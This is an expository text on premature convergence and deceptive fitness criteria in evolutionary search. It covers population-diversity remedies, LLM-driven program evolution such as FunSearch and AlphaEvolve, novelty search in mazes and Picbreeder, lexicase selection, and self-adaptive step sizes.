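One test for premature convergence is to put the lost alleles back by hand. For a population that has converged on a single 40-bit string, this involves flipping each bit in turn and scoring the result, which takes 40 evaluations. If any flip raises the score, the population had lost a useful allele. A population that has converged on 0000 in one trap block passes this test even though 0000 is not the best setting, because no single flip raises the score.

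Another test is to rerun the algorithm from new random populations. If the runs end at different scores, the worse ones converged prematurely. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that none did, since a deceptive criterion can lead all of them to the same inferior solution.

Recombining the final strings of separate runs is more informative. Suppose one run solved the first six of ten trap blocks and another solved the last six. Crossing their strings at a single point near the middle gives a child with all ten solved, which shows that each population had lost parts that the other still had. If no child scores higher than its parents, the runs may have lost the same parts.

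### Remedies and their costs

A larger population delays convergence caused by chance much more than convergence caused by selection. The table compares three settings, all with tournaments of two. The drift column is for a gene whose alleles are copied at random.

| Setting | Takeover time, generations | Halving by drift, generations | Evaluations per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 strings | 9 | 69 | 100 |
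| 1,000 strings | 13 | 693 | 1,000 |
| 100 strings, better one wins 60 percent of the time | 46 | 69 | 100 |

Using ten times as many strings slows drift tenfold but delays the takeover by only four generations. The larger population also starts with more copies of each useful part, which may be the bigger benefit. However, each generation needs ten times as many evaluations, which is a lot of computation if each one means running a long program.

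Weaker selection requires no extra computation per generation, but it slows the spread of improvements. When the better string wins only 60 percent of its tournaments, an improvement takes about five times as long to spread, and drift continues in the meantime. Goldberg and Deb consider starting with weak selection and gradually strengthening it, much as annealing lowers the temperature. They doubt that selection weak enough to protect the least noticeable useful genes would be practical.

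*Fitness sharing* divides each candidate's score by the number of similar candidates, so candidates in crowded regions are less likely to become parents. With peaks of height 9 and 5 and parents chosen in proportion to shared score, 100 candidates settle at about 64 on the higher peak and 36 on the lower, because the shared scores, 9/64 and 5/36, are then nearly equal. Someone has to decide what counts as similar, and comparing every pair takes 4,950 distance calculations per generation. Sharing also spreads the population thinly when there are many peaks. The ten trap blocks have 1,024 local optima, far too many for 100 strings to cover.

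*Crowding* needs fewer comparisons. Each child competes only with the member it most resembles, often one of its parents, so a good string can't directly displace a very different one. For the same reason, a useful allele spreads more slowly through the population, and many evaluations go to regions that never produce a good solution.

An *island model* splits the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. Each island loses variety faster than one big population would. In a group of 20, drift halves the diversity in about 14 generations. But the islands tend to lose different alleles. Suppose two alleles are equally good and equally common, and five islands of 20 each drift until only one allele remains on each island. The chance that all five end up with the same allele is only 1 in 16, so the population as a whole usually keeps both while the islands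 stay isolated, whereas a single population of 100 eventually loses one. An island model also requires extra choices, such as the number of islands, their size, and how often and how many members migrate.

A related design places the candidates on a grid and lets each mate only with its neighbours. If a good string can spread only one place up, down or sideways per generation on a 20 by 20 grid whose edges join, it needs at least 20 generations to take over the grid, compared with about 11 in a fully mixed population of 400. *On the Influence of Selection Operators on Performances in Cellular Genetic Algorithms* (2008) reports that, in 1,000 simulations on a grid of that size, the average takeover time rose as the selection rule more strongly favoured neighbours along one axis, and at the extreme takeover never happened.

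Restarting the whole population restores all the variety but discards all the progress. A partial restart adds a few random newcomers to the converged population, but they rarely survive. On the trap blocks, newcomers score about 13 on average, against perhaps 33 for the established strings. If ten of them join a population of 100, a newcomer wins a tournament only against another newcomer, so about one is left after one generation. Newcomers therefore need some protection from the established strings before they can contribute, and islands provide it.

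### Program evolution with language models

Since at least 2022, researchers have applied the same scheme to programs, with a large language model replacing random mutation. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to write new versions of a short program and scores each one automatically. FunSearch kept its programs on separate islands. It periodically emptied the half of the islands whose best programs scored lowest, then restarted each with a good program from a surviving island. This limits the harm from premature convergence on any one island, though every reset also replaces an independent line of search with a copy of a more successful one.

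*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to FunSearch that can evolve files of hundreds of lines rather than a single function of 10 to 20. FunSearch used millions of samples from a small language model, whereas AlphaEvolve needs only thousands from a stronger one. Evaluating a single candidate can take around 100 hours of computing, so a large population requires a great deal of it. AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method people had used since 1969. It found the new method by evolving a search program through 15 successive mutations.

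To preserve variety, AlphaEvolve combines islands with an idea from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts candidates into cells by their features and keeps the best in each cell. A short program then can't displace a long one just by scoring higher. Novikov and colleagues give few details, but *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes how OpenEvolve, an open-source system of the same type, does this. A new program joins its parent's island, where its complexity and other features determine its cell. It takes the cell if the cell is empty or if it outscores the program there. Self-editing coding agents use archives for a similar purpose.

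Novikov and colleagues also found that optimizing for several measures often improved results on the one they cared about. They suggest that programs which do well on different measures have different structures, and that showing the language model a mix of these programs leads it to propose more varied candidates.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) compared islands arranged in a ring, islands that all exchange programs with one another, and islands with no exchange. Some exchange was crucial for the best results, but too much reduced diversity and could make results worse. In *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026), which evolves programs that prepare data for prediction, merging all the islands into one pool hurt performance more than removing any other component.

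Wang, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models*, measured diversity and solution quality together. One task was to write a program that packs 26 non-overlapping circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Every method used the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 and had 1,000 program evaluations. The diversity score reflects how much the text of the programs differs.

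| Method | Best sum of radii | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| One population | 2.499 | 0.61 |
| Two islands with frequent migration | 2.425 | 0.48 |
| Two isolated populations | 2.411 | 0.76 |
| EvoDiverse | 2.546 | 0.78 |

The two islands exchanged programs so often that they became nearly identical and ended with less diversity than a single population. Isolation preserved diversity but gave the worst result, so diversity alone isn't enough to produce a good one.

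EvoDiverse runs a "cold" population with harsh selection and a "hot" one with lenient selection, and proposes swaps of one program from each. If the hot program is better, the swap always goes ahead. If it is worse by d, the swap goes ahead with probability exp(−kd), and the algorithm keeps adjusting k so that it accepts roughly 30 to 50 percent of proposals. Good programs thus move to the cold population for refinement, while weaker but unusual ones can survive in the hot one.

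None of the four methods reached the best packing. Novikov and colleagues list a previous record of 2.634 for this problem, which AlphaEvolve raised slightly, so all four runs ended with improvements still available. Lost variety is a plausible reason the two islands fell short, but it can't be the main reason for the isolated populations, which remained diverse. Each of those had half the evaluations and no access to the other's discoveries, so they may just have needed more time. The table has no error bars, so the smaller differences in score could be luck.

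Wang and colleagues' results on molecules are more mixed, though they do include error ranges. The task was to find varied molecules that a computer model predicts will block a given protein. For the protein JNK3, EvoDiverse ended with about 90 distinct candidates, against about 50 for the standard method, and its ten best averaged 0.74, against 0.66. For a second protein, GSK3β, the two methods' ten best both averaged 0.82, and the isolated populations did slightly better, at 0.85. Increasing only the randomness of the language model's output gave the lowest average on both proteins.

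### When mutation itself repeats

The classical theory assumes that mutation supplies new variants without favouring any. A language model is strongly biased towards certain ways of writing code, so it may keep proposing the same few programs even when selection doesn't favour them.

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, tested this by removing selection. They asked Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small language model, to mutate a program, then to mutate the result, and so on for 300 steps, accepting every valid change. The programs were written in a tiny language for steering an agent around a grid. They ran a chain for each combination of 50 instruction wordings and three starting programs, 150 in all. For comparison, they ran another 150 chains using a standard random mutation, which replaces part of the program with randomly generated code.

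Besides distinct programs, they counted distinct *skeletons*, which are programs with the specific actions, directions and sensor tests blanked out. Random mutation visited about 143 skeletons per chain, while the median chain from the language model visited about 10. Of the language model's chains, 87 percent visited fewer than 20 skeletons, so more than 93 percent of their steps returned to a skeleton the chain had already visited. Some chains ended up alternating between two programs.

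The wording of the instruction strongly affected how many skeletons a chain produced. In 30 repeated chains, "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" produced an average of 140 skeletons, about as many as random mutation, whereas "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" produced 1.7. Instructions that seemed to mean the same thing often gave very different results, so it is safer to measure an instruction's effect than to guess it. The number of skeletons also varied widely by model, from as few as one in a chain for Claude Sonnet 4 to as many as 225 for GPT-5 Mini with reasoning, but each model had only one chain per instruction.

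These chains test only the mutation step, and selection in a complete search may push it out of such loops. The comparison also uses only the programs' form, so it can miss differences in behavior between programs with the same skeleton and count programs that do the same thing as different. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) instead compares programs by the trajectories they follow while solving a problem. With the same number of islands, managing the population by this measure made programs more alike within each island and more different between islands than FunSearch's method did.

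If the repetition carries over to full searches, it weakens the usual remedies. Islands only preserve existing differences, so a language model that favours one structure will tend to propose it on every island. Feedback can narrow the search further. *Heuristic Search as Language-Guided Program Optimization* (2026) describes this in ReEvo, a system in which the language model reflects on earlier results before proposing the next program. The reflection helped with local refinement, but it also led ReEvo to keep elaborating a few successful programs. Choosing more varied parents improved every system in the comparison, and ReEvo improved the most.

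## When rising scores lead away from the goal

Islands, crowding and weaker selection keep a population varied for longer, but they don't change the criterion. If the criterion is deceptive, so that higher scores lead away from the best solution as in the trap function, even a varied population can move away from that solution. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the everyday example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the fingers inside it are pulled apart. To get free, a person has to push the fingers together first. A search that scored every move by how far the fingers had come out would reject that push.

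The term *deception* goes back to David Goldberg, who used it in 1987 for problems where combining good small parts doesn't produce the best whole. Lehman and Stanley apply it more loosely, to any problem where a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows the score is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time. They like the word because it places the fault in the score. But their definition can't separate deception from ordinary difficulty, since a search may also fail if its moves are too short or its budget is too small. A fair test changes only the rule for choosing parents and keeps the budget and the rest of the algorithm the same. If choosing parents at random works just as well, the score isn't guiding the search. If some other rule works much better, the moves and the budget were adequate.

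### A robot in a maze

Lehman and Stanley ran this test with a simulated robot that has to get through a maze in a fixed time. The robot has six rangefinders, which measure the distance to the nearest wall in six directions, and four sensors that indicate the rough direction of the goal. A neural network takes these readings and outputs two forces, one to turn the robot and one to drive it. The candidates are networks, so the search is for a controller that can find its way from what it senses, rather than for a route on a map.

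The search algorithm was NEAT, which starts from small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. The population was 250 networks, and a run could test up to 250,000. In the score-driven version, a network's score was

f = b − d,

where d is the distance from the robot to the goal when time runs out, and b is a constant that keeps the score positive. A robot that finished within five units of the goal had solved the maze.

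Both mazes contain dead ends that bring the robot close to the goal but leave a wall in between. In the medium maze, a robot can score higher than it would in the dead end by weaving partway along a harder route. In the hard maze, the correct route first leads through places that score much worse than the dead end. A robot that has learned the first half of that route scores lower than one in the dead end, so selection tends to remove it.

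Lehman and Stanley ran the algorithm 40 times on each maze with each of three rules for choosing parents. The first rule favoured robots with high scores, the second was random, and the third favoured robots that ended up somewhere new.

| Rule for choosing parents | Medium maze, runs solved | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
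| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |

The score helped on the medium maze, where following it solved every run and choosing at random solved about half. Searching for novelty was still three times faster, averaging about 18,000 evaluations against 56,000. On the hard maze, following the score was no better than choosing at random. (The paper reports three solved runs for the score-driven search in one place and four in another, which doesn't affect the comparison.) Novelty search solved nearly every run with the same algorithm, so the moves and the budget were adequate and the score caused the failure.

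More structural variety would probably not have helped, because NEAT already encourages it through a form of fitness sharing. It groups networks by structural similarity and makes them compete mainly within their group. This protects networks with different structures, but they can still all drive into the same dead end.

More computing does help, but the amount needed is large. If the 37 failed score-driven runs used their full budgets, each success took at least three million evaluations. Novelty search took about 42,000 per success, including the one failed run. Velez and Clune (2014) reran the hard maze for *Novelty Search Creates Robots with General Skills for Exploration* and needed 306 score-driven runs to get 50 solutions, although they allowed each run 500,000 evaluations. On the same assumption, that is more than two and a half million evaluations per success. So many evaluations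 are practical only because each one takes little computing.

### Rewarding what is new

The method behind the third row of the table is *novelty search*. The user first decides how to describe a candidate's behaviour. For the maze, Lehman and Stanley used only the robot's final position. The search then repeats four steps.

1. It runs each new robot and records its behaviour.
2. It measures how far that behaviour lies from the most similar ones in the current population and in an archive of earlier behaviours.
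3. If the distance is above a threshold, it adds the behaviour to the archive.
4. It breeds from the robots with the greatest distances.

The distance in the second step is the *sparseness* of the region around a behaviour x:

ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k.

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k behaviours nearest to x. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15 and, in the maze, measured the distance between two behaviours as the squared distance between their end points.

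An example with k = 2 and ordinary distances shows how the reward changes. Suppose three robots in a long corridor have ended at 0, 1 and 2 metres, and a new one ends at 10. Its two nearest neighbours are 8 and 9 metres away, so it scores 8.5 and is very likely to become a parent. Most of its offspring end up nearby. Once two of them have stopped at 9 and 11 metres, a robot that drives exactly as before and ends at 10 scores only 1, so a robot now has to end up somewhere else to score well.

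The score that novelty search gives a robot therefore depends on what the search has already found, even though the formula stays the same. A dead end scores well only while it is new, whereas under the distance score the thousandth robot in the dead end scores as well as the first. Fitness sharing also lowers the scores of crowded candidates, but only while the crowd is there. Novelty search's archive keeps the score low after the population has moved on, which makes the search less likely to return. The archive doesn't need to keep every entry. With an archive limited to the latest 250 entries, novelty search solved the hard maze in all 40 runs.

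Novelty search still checks whether each robot has reached the goal, so that the search can stop when one does, but it doesn't use the goal to choose parents.

Lehman and Stanley also tried a harder task, in which a simulated two-legged robot has 15 seconds to walk as far as it can. Early robots all fall over, and a score based on distance favours those that fall the furthest, which is a poor basis for learning to walk. Novelty search described each robot by its position at each second. Over 50 runs, its best walkers averaged 4.0 metres, against 2.9 for score-driven search, and the single best covered 13.7 metres, against 6.8. Over 40 percent of the score-driven runs settled on a robot that lunged forward without a repeating gait. The advantage of novelty search was much smaller here than in the hard maze, whose walls were designed to be deceptive.

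### Breeding a skull

For most goals, we can't see in advance which paths are dead ends. Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures, gave researchers another way to look at the problem. Secretan, Beato and colleagues describe it in *Picbreeder* as an experiment in collaborative evolution. A visitor saw 15 images, picked the ones they liked and got a new set bred from those. They could publish a result, and anyone else could carry on from it. A small network drew each image by calculating the brightness of every point from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. An algorithm called NEAT bred the networks. The site as a whole had no goal, though individual visitors may have had something in mind.

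In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) took six published images and tried to breed each one again, this time deliberately. They used the same algorithm and the same kind of network, but a program replaced the visitors and scored each image by how closely its pixels, and the differences between adjacent pixels, matched the target's. They ran the search 20 times for each target, with a population of 150 and up to 30,000 generations, or as many as 4.5 million images per run.

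| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that matched it | Connections in the original network | Connections when bred again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 of 20 | 5 | 23 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 | 7 | 26 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 | 75 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 | 57 | – |

Visitors had reached the Skull in 74 generations of 15 images, or about 1,100 images along its line of descent. Its ancestors include pictures that look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Each was a *stepping stone*, a candidate from which something much better is within reach, but a program that scored images by their likeness to a skull would have discarded them. The Eye's ancestors also look nothing like an eye for about seven generations. In the one run that bred the Eye again, the intermediate images did resemble it, and the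 search took 4,840 generations. Woolley and Stanley conclude that comparing images more accurately would make the problem worse, because it would penalise the useful ancestors even more.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the score-driven search, because Woolley and Stanley chose the targets after visitors had found them. Shuffling a pack of cards always produces some order, but shuffling again will almost never reproduce it. The 1,100 images also leave out the breeding that led to other pictures, and the site's archive holds more than 9,000 pictures. Woolley and Stanley anticipate part of this objection. They say people find it virtually impossible to breed the Skull again from scratch, and suggest judging Picbreeder by how regularly it produces interesting images of any kind. That standard is reasonable for a search without a goal, but it doesn't show that someone who needs a picture of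 a skull should stop aiming for one.

A target also harms some methods less than others. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, a 2025 paper on how networks represent what they learn, reports that gradient descent with the Skull as its target produced an effectively identical image. Woolley and Stanley's search had no gradient to follow, only one score per image, and it also had to find the network's structure. Their result is therefore evidence about evolutionary search with a target and should not be extended to every kind of optimisation.

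The copied skull's network differs from the original's. In the network that visitors bred, changing a single weight can open the mouth or close an eye, but similar changes in the trained copy distort the whole picture. The larger networks in the table also suggest that a search rewarded for each small gain in resemblance patches the picture together. The resulting network may match the target perfectly and still be a poor starting point for further changes.

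Picbreeder's visitors had varied tastes, and that variety may matter as much as the lack of a goal. In *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5, an AI model that can interpret images, choose the pictures instead. They measured how widely the results spread across a space in which similar pictures lie close together. The human archive scored 0.68 and random choices scored 0.61. The model scored 0.67 with 1,000 separate simulated users, but only 0.51 with one simulated user that had a long memory of past choices. In one of those long-memory runs, the highest-rated pictures were all soda-can lids with the top rating of 5. The search narrowed even without a fixed target because the model's preference for certain pictures became the criterion.

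The model also bred a skull, and changing that skull's weights had an effect between those seen in the other two. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, the accompanying paper, warns that the comparison mixes several differences. The skulls weren't the same to begin with, and evolution could change the structure of its networks while gradient descent could not.

### Is it better to ignore the goal?

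Lehman and Stanley end their paper by advising that "to achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them". Taken literally, this goes beyond what their experiments show, and they warn against concluding that novelty search is better in general. Its success in the maze depended heavily on how they described behaviour.

When Lehman and Stanley described a robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39. Under that description, a robot in the dead end 30 units from the goal is identical to one 30 units away on the correct route. Once the search has found the dead end, it gives the useful robot no credit for novelty. A coarse description does less harm if it distinguishes between distant places. Lehman and Stanley also divided the maze into a grid and treated robots that ended in the same square as identical. Even with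 only 16 squares, the search needed about 117,000 evaluations on average, roughly three times as many as usual.

Novelty search also needs limits on how easy it is to be new. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so robots could drive off into empty space. A robot could then end somewhere new by leaving at a slightly different angle, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search solved this version in 5 of 100 runs and score-driven search in 2, a difference that could be due to chance.

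A long description isn't necessarily a problem. When Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position at 200 moments, which makes 400 numbers per robot, novelty search still solved the enclosed maze without a significant loss of speed. They suspect that NEAT helps because it begins with small networks, which tend to produce simple behaviour. The number of measurements therefore matters less than how much a robot has to learn before it can do something the search will count as new.

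Choosing parents at random solved the maze in only 4 of 40 runs, which counts against some critics' argument that novelty search is really random or exhaustive search. To test this further, Velez and Clune moved 50 novelty-search networks that had solved the hard maze into a larger one. The networks explored more of the new maze than random networks did, even before evolving further, and after further evolution they were significantly faster at reaching 10 of 14 new goals. They did about as well as networks from score-driven search, which suggests that novelty search had produced general skills such as avoiding walls. But all the evolved networks in this comparison had already solved a maze, and any network that can do that probably has such skills, so the test is better evidence about successful networks than about what networks learn during a typical novelty search run.

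Novelty search doesn't reward refining a solution, so combining it with a score is an obvious next step. Lehman and Stanley report experiments by Jean-Baptiste Mouret on the same maze task, in which novelty alone was fastest but novelty combined with closeness to the goal gave more precise solutions. Adding the score also brings back some of the deception, so the combination won't help on every task.

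In another combined method, a person chooses whether to breed from robots they like, run a short novelty search, or improve a robot by its score. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, found that this method solved the mazes three to four times faster than novelty search alone. But a person watching robots in a maze can often tell which are making progress, and the automatic methods didn't have that knowledge.

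*Quality-diversity* methods look for many different candidates that are each good of their kind. One of these methods, MAP-Elites, groups candidates into cells by their behaviour and keeps the best one in each cell. AlphaEvolve borrows from it. If the cells are places in a maze, a robot that ends far from the goal can't be replaced by one that ends in the dead end, so it remains available as a stepping stone. MAP-Elites doesn't change the score, but it only compares candidates within the same cell. Like novelty search, it depends on someone choosing a useful description of behaviour.

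Surprise is another moving criterion that works, besides novelty. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2017) describes an algorithm that predicts a population's next behaviour from its recent generations, then rewards robots that depart from the prediction. Unlike novelty search, it can reward a return to places the search has already visited. Across four designed mazes and 60 generated ones, surprise search was at least as efficient as novelty search, and on the generated mazes it succeeded more often and was faster on average. The tests used only mazes, so they are weak evidence of how it would perform on other kinds of problem.

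### Keeping the goal but splitting it

Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023) argue in *Objectives Are All You Need* that a search can escape deception without measuring novelty. They split the score into parts and let candidates that do well on some parts become parents. In their maze, a robot gains points for each step towards the goal and loses points for each step away. Over the whole journey, these points add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so the total carries the same information as Lehman and Stanley's score. Boldi and colleagues instead total the points separately for each region of the maze.

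Suppose two robots are trying to reach a goal. Robot A drives straight into a dead end. Robot B takes the correct route, which first leads away from the goal, and runs out of time partway.

| Robot | Points in left half | Points in right half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| B | −20 | 50 | 30 |

A search that uses the total always picks A. *Lexicase selection*, the rule Boldi and colleagues use, puts the partial scores in a new random order to choose each parent. It keeps only the candidates that are best on the first score, then the best of those on the second, and so on until one candidate is left or all the scores have been used. It picks A if the left half comes first and B if the right half does, so robot B becomes a parent half the time despite its lower total.

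Boldi and colleagues compared this method with MAP-Elites over 10 runs each, with the same number of evaluations. On their deceptive maze, lexicase selection with the undivided score failed to reach the goal. With 4, 16 or 64 partial scores, it reached the goal sooner than MAP-Elites did. They also tested both methods on the knight's tour, in which a chess knight has to visit all 64 squares exactly once. The score is the number of squares visited before the first mistake, and it is deceptive because a tour that misses only one square may look very different from any complete tour. Splitting the board into 16 or 64 parts gave longer tours than MAP-Elites, and more parts worked better than fewer.

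Dividing the maze into regions may be just another way of describing behaviour by place. Boldi and colleagues partly address this objection by splitting the score by time instead, for example into the points gained in each quarter of the run. On the deceptive maze, this worked about as well as splitting by region. It did worse when the aim was to find an energy-saving robot for every part of the maze, because a split unrelated to place did little to spread the search across the maze. They didn't run novelty search itself, and 10 runs on two deceptive tasks can't establish how the methods compare in general.

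Even so, their result weakens the case for abandoning goals. Each partial score is fixed, so a robot earns the same points whenever the search tests it. A moving criterion is one way out of a deceptive maze, but fixed scores can also work if they let a robot with a poor total have offspring. Splitting requires a score with several parts, such as the results of separate tests on a program, so it can't be used when the only result is a single pass or fail.

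## How self-modification can narrow its own search

In the maze experiments the robots changed, but the method for making new robots from old ones stayed the same. A system that also adapts its method needs a way to judge which methods are good, and most systems judge by recent results. They use a method more after it produces improvements and less after it fails. This usually speeds up the search. But a method that fails now may later be the only one that can find the next improvement, and the search may have dropped it by then.

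A self-improving system can stall because of its *proposals* (the candidates it generates), its *test* (which scores them), or its *credit rule* (which sets how much to use each method based on past results). The cause matters because a better test won't help if the system has stopped generating good candidates.

### Step sizes that shrink

*Evolution strategies* are evolutionary algorithms whose candidates are lists of real numbers. They mutate a candidate by adding a random amount to each number, and the *step size* σ sets how large those amounts typically are. Long steps work well far from an optimum and short ones close to it, so it helps to adjust σ during the search. In 1973 Ingo Rechenberg proposed the one-fifth rule, which lengthens the step if more than a fifth of recent mutations were improvements and shortens it if fewer were. Hans-Paul Schwefel later had each candidate carry its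 own step size. A child inherits its parent's step size multiplied by a random factor, and a step size spreads if the candidates that carry it survive.

Near an optimum, children with shorter steps survive more often. Suppose a parent in a one-dimensional search sits exactly at an optimum and has two children, one with half the step size of the other. Neither child can beat the parent, but the one with the shorter step lands closer to the optimum about 70 percent of the time. If children always replace their parents, the step size tends to fall over generations. This happens at local optima as well as at the global one.

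Rudolph (2001), in *Self-Adaptive Mutations May Lead to Premature Convergence*, proves that a search of this general kind can get stuck forever. He analyses a simplified version of the one-fifth rule rather than Schwefel's method. At each try, the search draws a random vector z and tests the candidate x + σz. Then it updates both the candidate and the step size:

- if the new candidate is better, x ← x + σz and σ ← aσ, with a > 1;
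- otherwise x stays where it is and σ ← bσ, with 0 < b < 1.

In Rudolph's scenario, the search is at a local optimum and everything better lies in a separate region some distance away. Every try fails until one lands in that region, and each failure multiplies the step size by a factor b < 1, so after k failures it has shrunk from σ₀ to σ₀bᵏ. Let pₖ be the chance that the next try succeeds. The chance that no try ever succeeds is the infinite product (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, which is greater than zero if the sum of all the pₖ is finite. Rudolph shows that the steps shrink quickly enough to make the sum finite.

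For example, suppose the local optimum is at 0 on a line and the better candidates are between 9 and 11. Mutations are normally distributed, the step size starts at 4, and each failure multiplies it by 0.9.

| Failures so far | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step size | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the next try escapes | 1 in 108 | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 18 billion | about 1 in 10⁷⁶ |

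The search has about a 1.8 percent chance of ever escaping, and nearly all of that chance comes from the first few tries. If the step size stayed at 4, the search would escape after 108 tries on average.

The mathematics resembles that of simulated annealing, where the chance of accepting a move that looks worse also must not fall too fast. Rudolph's *Self-Adaptation and Global Convergence*, an earlier paper on the one-dimensional case, shows that escape becomes certain with normal mutations if their variance σ² falls only about as fast as 1/log k, the same rate Hajek requires for the temperature in simulated annealing. Such a search would be extremely slow to refine whatever it found.

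The Cauchy distribution produces very long steps more often, which in the example raises the chance of ever escaping from 1.8 percent to about 22 percent, but it can't make escape certain. Rudolph's theorem covers every mutation distribution in which the coordinates are independent and share the same density, with a single peak at zero. It assumes that the search never accepts a worse candidate and that failures shrink the step by a constant factor. The result still holds if the search produces several children at a time or adjusts the step only after a fixed number of tries. It doesn't cover Schwefel's version, although Rudolph sees no obvious reason for algorithms that discard their parents to behave differently.

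A minimum step size restores the guarantee of eventually reaching the global optimum, under some conditions on the criterion. This may be of little use in practice, since with a minimum of 0.5, each try in the example would have about a 1 in 10⁷² chance of escaping. Rudolph's more useful suggestion is to keep the adaptive steps but add one child per generation from a Cauchy distribution with a fixed scale. At a scale of 4, one of these added children would escape after about 45 generations on average, while the other children went on refining the current solution. With many dimensions the wait would be far longer, and Rudolph says he doesn't know whether the method helps in practice. Repeated runs also help. If one run in five ends at a good enough optimum, the chance that 20 independent runs all miss is about 1 percent.

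Steps can shrink too early even when there is no local optimum nearby. In *Premature Convergence in Constrained Continuous Search Spaces*, Kramer (2008) studies searches whose best solution lies on the boundary of the permitted region. Suppose a two-dimensional search has reached a straight boundary, and moving towards the boundary raises the score ten times as fast as moving along it. Steps across the boundary are rejected, so only about 1.6 percent of directions lead to a permitted improvement, however short the step. The one-fifth rule shortens steps when fewer than a fifth of them succeed, so it keeps shortening them even though the search could go on improving by following the boundary.

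In these examples the problem is in the proposals. The test would have accepted any candidate between 9 and 11, but the search had practically stopped proposing them. Adapting step sizes can still help. Rudolph notes that adaptive searches approach an optimum exponentially fast once they are close to it, whereas fixed steps are slow to locate it precisely. Dang and Lehre prove that some evolutionary algorithms on discrete problems become much faster when candidates carry their own mutation settings. The danger is in treating a run of failures as evidence that long steps are useless, when it may only mean that good candidates are rare.

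### When a habit scores better than learning

A system can also never acquire a better way of adapting. Researchers who evolve neural networks often want the networks to learn during their lifetimes, so they can cope with changes evolution didn't prepare them for. But the fitness score may favour networks that don't learn.

The standard test is a *T-maze*, a corridor that ends in a junction with one arm on each side. An agent visits the maze many times, and the larger reward sometimes changes sides. Suppose the agent makes 100 visits, one arm is worth 10 points and the other 2, and the better arm starts on the left and switches sides once. An agent with a fixed habit always turns left. A partly developed learner responds unreliably to its earlier rewards, so it picks the better arm on only 80 percent of visits. A full learner starts on the left and makes one mistake, on the first visit after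 the switch.

| Better arm switches after visit | 50 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always turns left | 600 | 840 | 920 |
| Partly developed learner | 840 | 840 | 840 |
| Full learner | 992 | 992 | 992 |

If the switch comes after visit 90, selection favours the habit over the partly developed learner, although a full learner would beat both. To reach the full learner, evolution would have to produce it in a single jump or keep the weaker learners long enough to improve them. If the switch comes after visit 50, the partly developed learner is already ahead of the habit, so the trap disappears. The trap is therefore worst when learning makes little difference to the score.

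In *How Novelty Search Escapes The Deceptive Trap Of Learning To Learn*, Risi, Vanderbleek and colleagues (2009) evolved networks in a T-maze whose degree of deception they could adjust. Search driven by the score tended to settle on fixed habits. Novelty search did significantly better, because it can reward the difference in behaviour between a network that learns and one that doesn't, even when learning barely improves the score or lowers it. In the follow-up, *Evolving Plastic Neural Networks With Novelty Search*, Risi, Hughes and Stanley (2010) report that novelty search found intermediate behaviours that could lead to learning, and that score-driven search missed them.

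The same trap can affect other abilities. *Overcoming Deception in Evolution of Cognitive Behaviors* describes three versions of the T-maze, which require agents to communicate, remember or learn. Each ability may need several new pieces of neural structure that help only once all are in place. Score-driven evolution often ended with simple behaviour that used none of these abilities, while novelty search often evolved the ones the task required.

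The main problem here is the test. Novelty search found learners by changing how the search chose parents, so suitable mutations must have been available. The score correctly measured how well each agent did in the maze, but it poorly predicted which agents were worth developing further. Coding agents that rewrite themselves raise a similar problem, because an agent's own score can be a poor predictor of its *metaproductivity*, or how good its descendants become.

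More frequent switches would be a simpler remedy in this example, and would need no measure of novelty. But they only work if the designer already knows which ability is missing and can build a test that rewards its early stages. They also change the task. If the real task has only one switch, after visit 90, perfect learning gains the agent only 72 points over the fixed habit, which might not justify developing it.

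### How AM ran out of useful concepts

In the 1970s and early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built two programs that bear directly on whether a search can improve its own methods. The first, AM, appeared in 1976 as his doctoral work. It explored elementary mathematics, starting from concepts about sets and using 243 *heuristics*, rules of thumb for suggesting what to try next and judging whether the result is interesting. AM could add new concepts it found, but it couldn't change its heuristics.

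AM stored the definition of each concept as a small Lisp program. The program for "set of sets" checked that something was a set and that each of its members was also a set. To get a more general concept, AM could replace "set" with "list" throughout and treat the result as a new definition. Then it looked for examples and patterns. Such edits eventually led it to arithmetic, which attracted a great deal of attention. Lenat later played down this result because AM started with the concept of a collection in which items can repeat, which is already a natural way to represent the numbers in a sum or product.

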